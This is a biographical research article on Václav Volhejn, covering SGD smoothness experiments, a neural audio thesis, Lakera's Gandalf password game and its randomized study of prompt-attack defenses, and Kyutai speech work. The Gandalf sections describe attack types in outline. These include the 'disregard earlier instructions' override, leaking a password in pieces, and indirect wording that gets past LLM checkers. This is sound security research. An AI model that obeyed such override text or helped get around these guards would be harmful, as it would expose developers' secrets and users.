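# Václav Volhejn: research career from machine learning theory to LLM security at Lakera and speech models at Kyutai

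## Education and research before Lakera

Václav Volhejn is a machine learning researcher who designed Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. In 2020 he and Christoph Lampert contributed a paper on neural network theory to the German Conference on Pattern Recognition, both listing IST Austria, a research institute near Vienna, as their affiliation. He wrote his master's thesis at ETH Zürich on speeding up neural networks that synthesize musical sound. He made Gandalf at the security company Lakera, where he was an applied machine learning scientist, according to Product Hunt's *Václav Volhejn* profile. A 2025 paper based on the game's data lists him as one of three equal first authors. By October 2025 he was working on speech models at the Paris lab Kyutai, according to his article *Neural audio codecs* (2025) on the lab's website.

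A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A training program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired answer, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. A token is one unit of a model's input or output, such as a piece of a word or a coded slice of sound. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token of text. It can write whole answers by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the end of the text, and further training makes it follow instructions. Developers who build a product on an LLM usually give it a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that comes before the user's message. A shop might use one to limit its assistant to orders and refunds. The model receives the system prompt and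 the user's message as a single sequence of tokens, which is important for Volhejn's later work on security.

His two documented projects from before Lakera used far smaller networks and no text at all.

### Does training favor smooth functions?

The 2020 paper starts from an old puzzle about why large neural networks do well on new data. Textbook statistics predicts that a model with too much capacity will memorize its training examples, including the noise, and do badly on new ones. Neural networks have enough capacity to do this, and researchers have trained them to fit images with random labels. Yet on real labels, a larger network often does better on new data, even when a smaller one already fits the training set perfectly. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and some are useless on any other data, so the explanation must lie in which setting the training procedure finds.

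That procedure is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. No step explicitly favors simple functions, but theorists suspect that SGD tends to find them anyway. They call such a tendency an implicit bias. In *Does SGD implicitly optimize for smoothness?*, Volhejn and Lampert (2021) tested the version of this idea in which "simple" means smooth, so that SGD would end up with one of the smoothest functions the network could use to fit the data.

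The trouble is that smoothness has no single definition for a function with hundreds of inputs. Volhejn and Lampert wrote down four, all of them arranged so that a low number means a smooth function. Two are first-order measures, which depend on how steep the function is. The gradient norm is the average steepness over the data:

GN(f) = E ‖∇f(x)‖

Here x is a random image, ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of the output with respect to each pixel, the bars denote the vector's length, and E is the average over images. They estimated this average from 1,000 images that the network had not trained on. The function path length adds up every rise and fall in the network's output as one image gradually blends into another, then averages this total over 1,000 pairs of images.

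Steepness doesn't fully capture smoothness, though. A straight line that climbs from 0 to 1 has the same average slope and path length as a line that stays flat for half the distance and then climbs twice as fast, but most people would call the straight line smoother. The other two measures are second-order, meaning they depend on how much the slope changes. Gradient path length uses the same blend between two images but adds up changes in the gradient instead of changes in the output.

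The last measure, the weights product, is calculated from the network's parameters alone, without data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero until its weighted input passes a threshold, after which its output increases linearly, so each unit adds one bend to the function. The sharpness of the bend depends on the length of the unit's incoming weight vector multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight. The weights product is the sum of these values over all the units.

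Volhejn and Lampert trained their networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made a separate problem from each of the 45 possible pairs of digits, with 5,000 images of one digit (target value −1) and 5,000 of the other (target value 1). The networks had a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. Training stopped when the average squared error fell below 0.00001, so that all the networks fitted their data about equally well. The starting weights were a tenth of the usual size, because small starting weights tend to give smoother functions. This choice favours the conjecture, so a failure in these experiments is stronger evidence than a success.

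If SGD finds the smoothest function that passes through the training points, adding points can never make that function smoother, because each new point adds a constraint. In one test of this idea, Volhejn and Lampert trained networks on eight nested training sets, from 64 to 8,192 images, three times for each pair of digits, and checked whether roughness rose at every step. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is perfect and is near 0 when there is no pattern. The two second-order measures scored 1.0 on all 45 problems. The gradient norm averaged 0.16 and the function path length 0.07, with wide scatter.

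A perfect score here is weaker evidence that SGD minimizes roughness than it seems, because any process in which the weights grow as the data gets harder to fit would also produce one. The other test is a more direct search for a smoother network that fits the data just as well. If one exists, SGD was not minimizing that kind of roughness. To search for one, Volhejn and Lampert added a penalty to the training objective, equal to the smoothness measure times a coefficient, and raised the coefficient as far as they could while the network still reached the same tiny training error.

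| Measure | Order | Kendall's τ | Roughness, plain SGD | Roughness, with penalty | Share of roughness left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | first | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Function path length | first | 0.07 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Gradient path length | second | 1.0 | 2.62 | 2.35 | 0.89 |
| Weights product | second | 1.0 | 12.84 | 11.57 | 0.90 |

The last column counts only the roughness above the lowest value that a fitting network could conceivably have. For function path length, that minimum is 1, because half of all image pairs show two different digits, and between those the output has to travel at least from −1 to 1. The penalty removed about 70 percent of the first-order roughness above the minimum without worsening the fit. Much smoother networks existed that SGD had not found, so Volhejn and Lampert rejected both first-order measures.

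For the second-order measures, the penalty removed only about 10 percent. Volhejn and his co-author acknowledge that this supports their claim but doesn't prove it, since a better search might find smoother networks that the penalty missed. They tested only small networks on an easy dataset and left deeper and convolutional networks to future work. Volhejn is the first of the two authors, and the paper has no statement of who did what.

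The paper also left open which second-order measure SGD keeps low, and how. Three years later, Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) answered much of this for networks of the same type in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*. If the error surface around a solution curves too sharply for SGD's step size, the steps overshoot and training cannot settle there. They proved an upper bound on a second-order measure of roughness for any solution where SGD can settle. With step size η the bound is 1/η − 1/2, so raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the bound from 99.5 to 9.5. Their measure is closely related to the weights product. It sums the same quantity over the hidden units, but counts each unit according to where its crease falls in the data, with creases near the edge counting for little. The bound is a weaker result than a proof that SGD minimizes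 the measure, but it does point to second-order smoothness, as the MNIST experiments had.

The findings in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) qualify the rejection of first-order measures. Many ordinary training choices, including larger steps and smaller batches, lowered the average squared gradient over the training data, which is nearly the gradient norm. The two results are compatible because SGD can reduce steepness without bringing it near its lowest possible value. The penalty experiment measured how much further it could fall.

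Smoothness was of interest because it might explain good performance on new data, but that explanation now looks more doubtful. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that the solutions where gradient descent can settle generalize, but that the benefit fades exponentially as the number of inputs grows. In the worst case, the error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. Halving the error then takes about 32 times as much data with 9 inputs, and about a thousand times as much with 19. This happens because a unit can have very large weights but respond to so few examples, at the edge of the data, that it hardly changes the curvature of the error surface. In one of their simulations, training with a large step ended with an error of about 1.1, compared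 with 0.055 for training with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights.

Theorists have not settled the matter since. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) still call the understanding of implicit bias in nonlinear networks incomplete. They find a different kind of simplicity in very wide networks trained with slightly noisy SGD and a penalty on large weights. The hidden units line up along a limited number of directions, so the function has few distinct creases, though these may be sharp.

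### Accelerating Neural Audio Synthesis

For his master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Accelerating Neural Audio Synthesis*, Volhejn tried to build a model that could produce musical sound in real time. He drew on two existing designs, DDSP and RAVE, and his most successful result came from his work with DDSP.

A DDSP (differentiable digital signal processing) model produces audio with a conventional synthesizer, which adds up sine waves at multiples of the pitch and mixes in filtered noise. The neural network only sets the synthesizer's controls, such as the strength of each sine wave at a given moment, so it doesn't have to generate the thousands of numbers that make up each second of the sound wave. "Differentiable" means the training program can trace an error in the finished sound back through the synthesizer to the network's weights.

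The audio examples that Volhejn published with the thesis demonstrate this with a violin. Software extracts the pitch and loudness of a recording over time and discards the rest. The model then approximates the original sound from these two curves. Its training data consisted of four violin pieces, so its output always sounds like a violin. It can therefore also be used for timbre transfer, where it takes the pitch and loudness of a singing voice or a guitar and produces the same melody on a violin.

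Volhejn shrank the decoder, the part of the network that turns the pitch and loudness curves into synthesizer controls. In his smallest model, DDSP-CNN-Tiny, the decoder is a short stack of convolutions only eight channels wide. A convolution computes each output from a few nearby points of the input, using the same small set of weights at every position. Leaving gaps between those points lets a small stack cover a longer stretch of time. The convolutions are also causal, so they use only past and present input, as a live instrument must. The curves have 50 values per second.

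DDSP-CNN-Tiny has fewer than 2,500 parameters, while the full DDSP model has about 6 million. The *DDSP* project page also presents a "tiny" violin model with about 240,000 parameters, roughly a hundred times the size of Volhejn's. DDSP-CNN-Tiny runs more than 800 times faster than real time on an ordinary processor (a CPU, with no graphics card), so it can produce ten minutes of sound in less than a second.

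A network this small can work because the synthesizer already has the physics of a pitched note built in, so the network only has to learn the character of one instrument. For the same reason, the model needs a clear melody to follow and a separate training run for each instrument.

Volhejn also tried to speed up the models without changing their design. He converted them for use with six software libraries for running neural networks, and tested quantization, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision so that the arithmetic takes less computing power.

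He ran a listening survey to check whether the small models still sounded right. It compared reference recordings with the output of the full DDSP model, two convolutional models (DDSP-CNN and the tiny version) and a quantized copy of each. The samples included violin and trumpet recordings that the models had to reconstruct, as well as a guitar, a clarinet, a flute and a man's voice turned into a violin. Volhejn concluded that DDSP-CNN-Tiny kept the quality of the full model. His judgment is subjective and limited to two instruments in his own survey, but listeners are the right judges because different waveforms can sound identical.

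Volhejn is the thesis's only author, so his contribution is easier to identify than in the smoothness paper, though he built the models on a modified copy of the existing DDSP software. Other researchers have since worked on the same problem. Giudici et al. (2025), in *Distilling DDSP Exploring Real Time Audio Generation on Embedded Systems*, count quantization among the methods that had already worked for DDSP models. They use distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, to fit such models onto embedded devices.

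## The Gandalf password game and the attack data it collected

David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021, with headquarters in Zürich and San Francisco. The company makes software that protects LLM applications from prompt attacks, which are inputs written to make an application depart from its intended behavior. These attacks are possible because LLMs do not strictly separate the developer's commands from the user's text. Check Point, a larger security firm, announced in September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera (Check Point, 2025).

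Sources differ slightly on Volhejn's title at Lakera. Product Hunt calls him an "Applied machine learning scientist", Lakera's *Gandalf Livestream* (2023), an announcement from December, a "Senior Applied ML Scientist", and Lakera's *Gandalf* (2024), an article from July, a "Senior ML Scientist". The word "applied" fits the work Lakera described in 2023, when he designed the first version of Gandalf and then moved on to improving the company's prompt injection detector. ("Prompt injection" is a common name for prompt attacks, though some writers use it only for attacks hidden in documents or websites.) Dated sources place him at Lakera from spring 2023 to July 2024, and the 2025 paper still lists the company as his affiliation.

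### Who made Gandalf

The game began at an internal hackathon in April 2023. According to Lakera, a blue team built defenses for an LLM that held a secret password, and a red team tried to make the LLM reveal it. The public version, launched in May, let anyone take the red team's role.

Two podcast episodes hosted by Guy Podjarny credit the game to different people. Snyk's *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber* introduces Haber, Lakera's chief executive, as the creator of Gandalf. Tessl's *Navigating AI Security with Gandalf's Creator* (2025) gives the same credit to Rojas-Carulla. Each episode seems to have called whichever founder was the guest the "creator", and Haber told Podjarny that "we built this thing".

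On GitHub, Volhejn calls Gandalf a game "I designed and we made at Lakera". Lakera's announcements for two livestreams in December 2023 support his account. They credited him with designing the initial version, called the software engineer Max Mathys one of the original developers, and credited Athanasios Theocharis with some of the later variants. Most likely, then, Volhejn designed the first version and built it with colleagues including Mathys, and others extended it.

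When Lakera redesigned the game's website in July 2024, it quoted Volhejn as saying that the team hadn't expected so much interest and that the interactive format seemed to reach people better than traditional teaching. He is not known to have published anything under his name alone about how serious prompt attacks are or how well defenses can stop them.

### How the game works

At each level, the system prompt gives the LLM a password. The player can send the model any number of messages and sees either its reply or a refusal. The player enters guesses in a separate box. The right password opens the next level, which has a new password and usually a stronger defense.

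The original game had seven levels, plus an extra one for players who finished them. Lakera built each level from a system prompt, a guard that checks the player's message, and a guard that checks the model's reply. At level 1, the system prompt contains the password but no instruction to protect it. Level 2 adds an instruction not to reveal the password under any circumstances. Later levels barely change the system prompt and add defenses outside the model.

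Level 3 blocks any reply that contains the exact password, so an altered form still gets through. Level 4 instead uses a second language model, which checks the message and reply together for a leaked password. It was one of the hardest levels, but it checks only one exchange at a time, so it misses a password revealed in pieces over several exchanges. Level 5 blocks messages that contain the words "password" or "secret". Level 6 replaces this word list with a language model meant to catch any question about the password. Players beat it more easily than the developers expected, since indirect references often got past the filter. Level 7 combines the defenses of levels 3, 4 and 6, and only about 8 percent of players got past it in the first weeks.

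The password also makes it easy to tell whether an attack worked. In most tests of LLM security this is hard to judge, so evaluators often ask whether a prompt looks malicious instead. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gandalf the Red* that this can make a defense look better than it is, because it may stop obvious attacks but miss subtle ones that succeed. In Gandalf, a prompt counts as a successful attack only if it leads the player to the password, however innocent or hostile it looks. Nobody has to interpret the model's reply, either. Even if the reply is a riddle that no automatic check would recognize as a leak, a player who solves it will type in the right word.

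These labels, however, describe a session, meaning one player on one level, better than they describe any single prompt. A player may assemble the password from several replies, so it is unclear which prompt to credit. A failed session may only mean that the player got bored. A correct guess can also come from someone who already knew the password, and Lakera published some of the original passwords when it explained the levels.

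Paid testers could hardly have produced as many attacks as the game collected. About 20 days after the launch, Lakera counted close to 9 million interactions from more than 200,000 people. Pfister and colleagues report more than one million players and over 40 million prompts and password guesses since May 2023, with a combined playing time of more than 25 years. Those totals were probably too low by the time the paper appeared, since Lakera had published the same player and prompt counts in July 2024, along with an average of about 107,000 prompts a day.

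The data is limited evidence of which defenses work best, because everyone who played the original game met the same levels in the same order. Players at level 7 had already beaten six levels, so they were more skilled than the average beginner and had more practice. If players beat levels 3 and 7 at the same rate, level 7 would still be the stronger defense.

### The randomized version

To compare defenses more fairly, Lakera ran a modified game from October 1 to November 7, 2024, that randomly assigned each player a defense. The team called it Gandalf-RCT, after medicine's randomized controlled trials. The paper has 26 authors, and Volhejn's part in the experiment's design can't be separated from that of his fellow first authors, Niklas Pfister and Manuel Knott.

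There were six levels. The table describes them for an ordinary chatbot.

| Level | Defense |
|---|---|
| A (tutorial) | None: the system prompt contains the password and no instruction to protect it |
| B (weak prompt) | One sentence in the system prompt forbids revealing the password |
| C1 (substring check) | Level B, plus a filter that blocks messages containing "password" or "secret" and replies containing the password |
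| C2 (LLM checker) | Level B, plus a separate call to the same LLM to judge whether the player has extracted the password |
| C3 (strong prompt) | A long system prompt with detailed rules and examples of requests to accept or refuse |
| D (combined) | The filter from C1, the checker from C2 and the prompt from C3 |

The chatbot was one of three setups. In the summarization setup, the model had to write a one-sentence summary of whatever text the player submitted. This imitates an indirect attack, in which the harmful instructions are inside a document that the model processes. In the topic setup, the model was only supposed to talk about wizards, much as a company might restrict its support assistant to its own products. The team adapted the defenses to each setup. In the topic setup, for example, the C1 filter blocked every message that did not contain the word "wizard".

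The team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. They left out GPT-4o, partly because it wasn't available when they designed the experiment and partly because they worried that a much stronger model would discourage players.

Each player got a random setup, a random model and a random order for the three C levels. Everyone played A and B first, and anyone who beat all three C levels went on to D. In a fixed order, the same C level would always have come last, when players had the most practice. If players had chosen their own model, those who preferred a certain model might also have been better at attacking it.

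Players were assigned a model at random, but they had to beat level B to reach the C levels, and level B was harder with some models than with others. In the general chatbot setup, 38 percent of level B sessions failed with GPT-4o-mini, compared with about 20 percent for each of the other two models. The players who reached the C levels with GPT-4o-mini were therefore probably better attackers on average, which could make that model's defenses look weaker than they were. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare models only by how much security a C level adds to level B. The difficulty of level B varied even more between setups, with 62 percent of players solving it in the general chatbot setup but only 26 percent in the summarization setup.

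A smaller effect of the same kind remains among the C levels, because players who gave up on the first one they met never saw the other two. If C3 was the hardest, the players who reached C1 or C2 were somewhat stronger on average than those who reached C3, since some of them had to beat C3 first. The comparison therefore understates how much harder C3 was.

The experiment also changed while it was running. At first, random assignment gave 60 percent of players GPT-3.5, 30 percent GPT-4o-mini and 10 percent GPT-4. On October 23, after looking for combinations that were short of data, the team changed these shares to 25, 37.5 and 37.5 percent and began sending more players to the summarization and topic setups. The assignment was still random, but GPT-4 received a much larger share of the late players than of the early ones, so a change in who was playing could look like a difference between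 models. Until October 21, a bug also put a second, incorrect password into the long system prompt of level C3 in the general setup. The team believed this made little difference to the difficulty, but didn't check.

The team showed the experiment to 1 percent of visitors, then to 10 percent and finally to everyone, but players could always switch to the classic game. Even when every visitor saw the new version first, only about 30 percent of all prompts went to its levels.

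The team collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 users, or about eight prompts per session. An appendix gives slightly lower counts of sessions and users for the published data. The team searched the prompts for personal information and removed 33 that contained an email address, a phone number or an IP address. Lakera says the public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has about 339,000 rows. This matches the number of prompts plus the players' 59,535 password guesses.

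Pfister and colleagues sorted the attacks into nine overlapping types. Some players asked directly for the password, while others claimed authority, invented an emergency, wrote in another language, disguised their request or asked for only part of the answer. The team labeled between 100 and 200 prompts by hand for each type and trained a simple classifier to label the rest, so the categories are approximate.

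The dataset covers only one kind of target, a short secret in a system prompt, and the paper lists this as a limit on how far its findings apply. It also contains no prompts from ordinary users, because everyone who plays Gandalf is trying to break it. The team therefore had to use other prompts to measure how much the defenses hurt legitimate users, which the paper's D-SEC framework scores separately from security.

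## Measuring how defenses affect attackers and legitimate users

Lakera's researchers released *Gandalf the Red* in January 2025 and published it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Volhejn is one of 26 authors, so the paper's conclusions should not be read as his personal views. Pfister and colleagues wanted to correct two weaknesses in earlier tests of defenses. Many tests replay a fixed list of attacks, although a real attacker who fails will try something else. Many also leave out legitimate users, so a defense that refused every request would get a perfect score.

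### How D-SEC scores a defense

In the D-SEC framework (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), a developer chooses a defense, and attackers and legitimate users then send prompts to the same application. D-SEC scores whole sessions instead of single prompts because an attacker needs only one successful prompt. It also assumes that people's behavior depends on the defense. An attacker who gets a refusal rewrites the prompt, while a legitimate user may rephrase the question or leave. Strictly speaking, each defense therefore needs to be tested with new sessions.

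The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attacker sessions that end without a successful attack. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of legitimate users' sessions that the defense does not block. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The developer combines them into a single score, called developer utility:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q is the security score (here AFR), R is the utility score (here SCR), and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much utility counts. The best defense blocks everything at λ = 0, where only security matters, and nothing at λ = 1.

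In an invented example, defense X scores 0.90 on security and 0.70 on utility, while defense Y scores 0.70 and 0.95. V is then 0.90 − 0.20λ for X and 0.70 + 0.25λ for Y, and the two are equal at λ = 0.20/0.45, or about 0.44. A bank might set λ at 0.2 and choose X, because V is 0.86 for X and 0.75 for Y. The developer of a recipe app might set λ at 0.7 and choose Y, because V is 0.875 for Y and 0.76 for X.

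Developers still have to choose λ, and an average over attackers can mislead where a single leak is a disaster. With an AFR of 0.93, 7 attackers in 100 get the secret. The team therefore also counted the prompts each successful attacker needed. Against GPT-4 as a general chatbot, the average was about 5 for the one-sentence prompt of level B, 34 for the long prompt of C3 and 87 for the combined defense of level D.

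### What the defenses cost legitimate users

The team represented legitimate users with 1,000 ordinary prompts drawn at random from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They also wrote 60 borderline prompts, which were harmless but meant to set off the defenses. They included questions about how to protect a password, how to convert "BINGO" to base64 and how many Rs are in "strawberry". The team sent both sets to every level and model in the general chatbot setup, and left out prompts that the undefended model refused.

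The table shows the results for the substring filter (C1), the LLM checker (C2) and the strong prompt (C3).

| Model | Level | AFR | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | C1 | 0.52 | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | C2 | 0.15 | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | C3 | 0.82 | 5.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | C1 | 0.66 | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | C2 | 0.56 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
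| GPT-4o-mini | C3 | 0.88 | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4 | C1 | 0.43 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4 | C2 | 0.39 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | C3 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

The choice of test users greatly affects the results. With GPT-4, the substring filter appears to disrupt legitimate use very little on ordinary prompts but severely on borderline ones. Its ban on the words "password" and "secret" would make it unworkable at an IT help desk. Its check on replies ignores capitalization, so when the password was IMPECCABLE, it would block a reply praising a band's "impeccable musicianship".

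The borderline rates are close to a worst case, since the team wrote the prompts with these defenses in mind. The rates are also imprecise. For GPT-4, only 57 borderline prompts remained after the exclusions, so the 95 percent confidence interval around 26.3 percent runs from about 16 to 40 percent. Pfister and colleagues recommend that developers use prompts from their own application, which are usually easy to collect.

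With GPT-4, the strong prompt stopped far more attackers than the filter and blocked fewer legitimate prompts, so it is the better choice at every λ up to and including 1. With GPT-4o-mini on borderline prompts, the LLM checker was less secure than the strong prompt but blocked fewer users, and the preference switches to the checker at a λ of about 0.76. That switch depends on very little data, since the strong prompt blocked 7 of 59 borderline prompts and the checker blocked 1.

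These results don't show that strong prompts are better than checkers in general. The team put more work into the strong prompt than into the checker, and advises against using the results to rank types of defense. The checker was also the same model as the chatbot, so an attack that worked on one was likely to work on the other.

A system prompt can also affect legitimate users by changing answers without causing refusals, which SCR does not measure. To check for such changes, the team compared the defended models' answers with those of the undefended model at level A. With GPT-4, the median answer was 98 percent as long under the weak prompt and 85 percent as long under the strong one. Cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and equals 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.96 under the weak prompt to 0.93 under the strong one. This drop is more informative than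 the distance from 1, because two runs of the same prompt would also differ somewhat.

With the strong prompt, the model refused almost no ordinary requests, but its answers still changed. It is less clear whether they got worse, since a shorter answer can be just as good and neither measure would detect that. The effect on legitimate users may also be smaller with better models. When the team later ran the same prompts through GPT-4o, its answers under the strong prompt were 89 percent as long as without a defense, and it refused none of the borderline prompts.

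### Combining defenses and ending sessions

A developer can gain by combining defenses that catch different attacks. In the game, each prompt had gone to only one defense, so the team took the last prompt of every C-level session in the general and topic setups, dropped those that level B's weak prompt could stop, and resubmitted the rest to all three defenses. At least one defense blocked 87 percent of these prompts, but all three blocked only 14.5 percent.

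Part of that gap exists because players wrote each prompt to beat a single defense. If a prompt was written to get past the substring filter, the other defenses were more likely to catch it. An attacker who faces all three at once will look for a prompt that passes all three. Level D is better evidence because it tested live players against the combined defenses. With GPT-4 in the general setup, 78 percent of sessions at that level failed, although every player who reached it had already beaten each defense separately.

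The simplest combination blocks a prompt if any one defense would. This gave an SCR of only 0.62 on the borderline prompts, compared with 0.99 for a rule that blocks only when all three agree. Three yes-or-no checks allow 256 rules, such as requiring two out of three, and the team searched all of them. At λ = 0.5 the best rule scored 0.79, against 0.75 for "any" and 0.57 for "all". At λ = 0.25 the best rule did no better than "any". The small gain at λ = 0.5 would probably shrink on new data, since the team seems to have chosen and scored the rules on the same prompts.

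A developer can also strengthen a defense by ending a session after a certain number of blocked prompts, since attackers usually fail several times before they succeed. The team tested this on successful attack sessions whose final prompt had passed all three defenses. They reran every prompt in those sessions and counted the blocks. Ending a session after three blocks by the combined defense would have stopped 75 percent of these attackers.

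The players had no reason to avoid being blocked, because the game did not penalize it. An attacker who knew about the limit could probe more carefully or open a new account. Rerunning old sessions cannot show such changes in behavior, even though D-SEC is built on the idea that attackers adapt to the defense. The 75 percent figure is therefore probably too high for attackers who know about the limit.

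The cost to legitimate users is harder to estimate, because both sets of test prompts consist of single messages. The team built artificial sessions by drawing prompts independently and gave them the same lengths as the attackers' sessions. If the defense wrongly blocks each prompt with probability p, the number of blocks K in a session of L prompts follows a binomial distribution. The session survives a limit of T blocks with probability

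P(K < T) = Σ C(L, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to T − 1

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts are blocked. For GPT-4 with the combined defense, p is 0.019 on ordinary prompts and 0.263 on borderline ones. With a limit of three, almost every ordinary session of eight prompts survives, but only about 65 percent of borderline sessions do. At 40 prompts, about 4 percent of ordinary sessions end early, and hardly any borderline session survives.

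Real prompts are not independent, though. Someone who needs help with a password will probably mention it repeatedly, while most other users never will. The best limit also depends on λ. It was two blocks at λ = 0.4 for the combined defense and borderline users.

### Narrower applications

The paper's other recommendation is to restrict what an application can do. Lakera presented the findings of Pfister and colleagues on its website and described more restricted applications as "inherently more secure", while the paper more cautiously calls its evidence encouraging. Players solved fewer levels with the summarizer and the wizard chatbot than with the general chatbot, whichever model they got. The table gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, in that order.

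| Setup | Average levels solved | Sessions that beat level B | Sessions that beat level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.95 / 1.50 / 1.73 | 79% / 62% / 80% | 19% / 0% / 22% |
| Summarization | 1.27 / 1.01 / 1.28 | 32% / 19% / 47% | 42% / 17% / 25% |
| Topic (wizards) | 1.81 / 1.12 / 1.37 | 66% / 27% / 48% | 22% / 20% / 12% |

Level D seems to contradict this. According to the paper, 2.9 percent of level D players won in the general setup, compared with 6.3 percent in summarization and 6.4 percent in topic. The authors don't explain the reversal, but their appendix suggests a reason. Far fewer players got through the earlier levels in the narrow setups, and those who did were probably better attackers. Their success at level D is therefore weak evidence of whether the narrow applications were easier to attack.

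The three percentages are also doubtful. In the topic setup, between 12 and 22 percent of sessions beat level D, depending on the model, so the overall rate cannot be 6.4 percent. The same problem occurs in summarization. The published percentages match the share of all players who solved level D divided by the share listed as having solved the C levels. In the general setup, the share listed for the C levels is 24.4 percent, but the strong prompt alone stopped at least 82 percent of the players who tried it, so 24.4 percent of all players cannot have beaten all three C levels. The calculation seems to include people who never reached level D. In the figures by model, the narrow setups still have the higher success rate in five of six comparisons, but very few players reached level D.

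Level B is a fairer test because nearly everyone passed the tutorial before it. The wizard chatbot's instruction was about as short as the general chatbot's, but it also limited the conversation to wizards. Attackers' success rate fell with every model, including from 80 to 48 percent with GPT-4. This is good evidence that a narrow task helped prevent password extraction. The summarizer's even lower rates are harder to interpret because at level B it also had three worked examples, which the general chatbot lacked, and one of them showed how to handle a request for the password.

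Narrowing the task also changed which attacks worked. The team estimated each attack type's success rate, adjusting for level and model. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked about half the time against the summarizer but only a fifth of the time against the general chatbot. The summarizer is supposed to treat the player's text as material to summarize, so an attacker first has to get it to follow the text as a command. Against the other two chatbots, players did better with indirect questions, requests for hints and requests for stories.

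The team measured how defenses affected legitimate users only in the general setup, so the experiment cannot show whether a narrow application gives a better trade-off. The wizard chatbot's substring filter shows how much a defense could hinder these users, since it would block a question about Merlin that didn't include the word "wizard".

### Adaptive attackers and agents since 2025

All of these results come from models released by 2024 and a single task, extracting a password. Later work supports the paper's argument for testing defenses against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of them. Some defenses hold up better. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks on the DRIFT defense with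 GPT-4o-mini raised the success rate from 2.6 to only 6.4 percent.

Much of the newer research concerns agents, which are LLM applications that can take actions such as sending emails or editing files. Attackers can target agents indirectly through the web pages and documents they read, as in Gandalf's summarization setup. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent per attempt. The participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, so a single real attempt would probably succeed less often.

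Attackers rarely stop after one attempt, so D-SEC counts sessions. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5 percent chance of success each time would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. NIST, the US standards agency, also advises that testing repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

Lakera continued its work on agents with the UK AI Security Institute. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected 194,331 attacks through a new Gandalf game and used the strongest 210 to compare 34 models. Models were generally harder to attack when they reasoned before answering, but larger models were not consistently safer. The comparison reuses fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how well each model would resist an attacker who adapts to it. It also doesn't measure utility, and the paper refers developers to D-SEC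 for the trade-off between security and utility. Four people who worked on the earlier paper also co-wrote this one, but Volhejn did not.

Other researchers have found that defenses reduce agents' performance by widely varying amounts. *ATrust* (2026) presents a defense that cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 50 to 4 percent and lowered performance by less than 2 percent when there was no attack. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models completed 51 to 87 percent of tasks before being trained to resist attacks and 1 to 80 percent afterward. *AgentDyn* (2026) describes agents that asked the user for confirmation so often that they finished much less of their work.

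The harm defenses do to legitimate users can be hard to see, as it was with Gandalf's system prompts. *The Price of Safety* (2026) uses only harmless conversations to examine defenses that screen what an agent stores in its memory and later retrieves. It found that the accuracy of the agent's answers did not reveal how often a defense had withheld a memory.

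## Speech models and writing at Kyutai

Kyutai is a nonprofit AI lab that openly releases much of its research. Volhejn moved there from Lakera between July 2024 and June 2025. Kyutai credits him as one of the nine creators of Unmute, a voice chat system that it released on May 22, 2025, according to Kyutai's *Blog*, so he probably started in or before spring 2025.

Volhejn called himself "Technical staff at Kyutai" on his GitHub profile as of April 2026, the latest dated source for his position. Kyutai's job notice *Technical Staff* uses the title for researchers who work on speech, video and other generative models.

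### Unmute and its speech models

Unmute lets people talk to a text LLM. A speech-to-text model, Kyutai STT, transcribes what the user says, the LLM writes an answer, and a text-to-speech model, Kyutai TTS, reads it aloud. The pauses would add up if each part waited for the previous one to finish, so the team built both speech models to stream, which means they start producing output before the input has ended.

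Unmute also has to detect when the user has finished talking. Most voice systems wait for a fixed period of silence, so they can interrupt someone who pauses mid-sentence. Kyutai STT instead estimates the probability that the user is done, and the length of the wait depends on the words and intonation.

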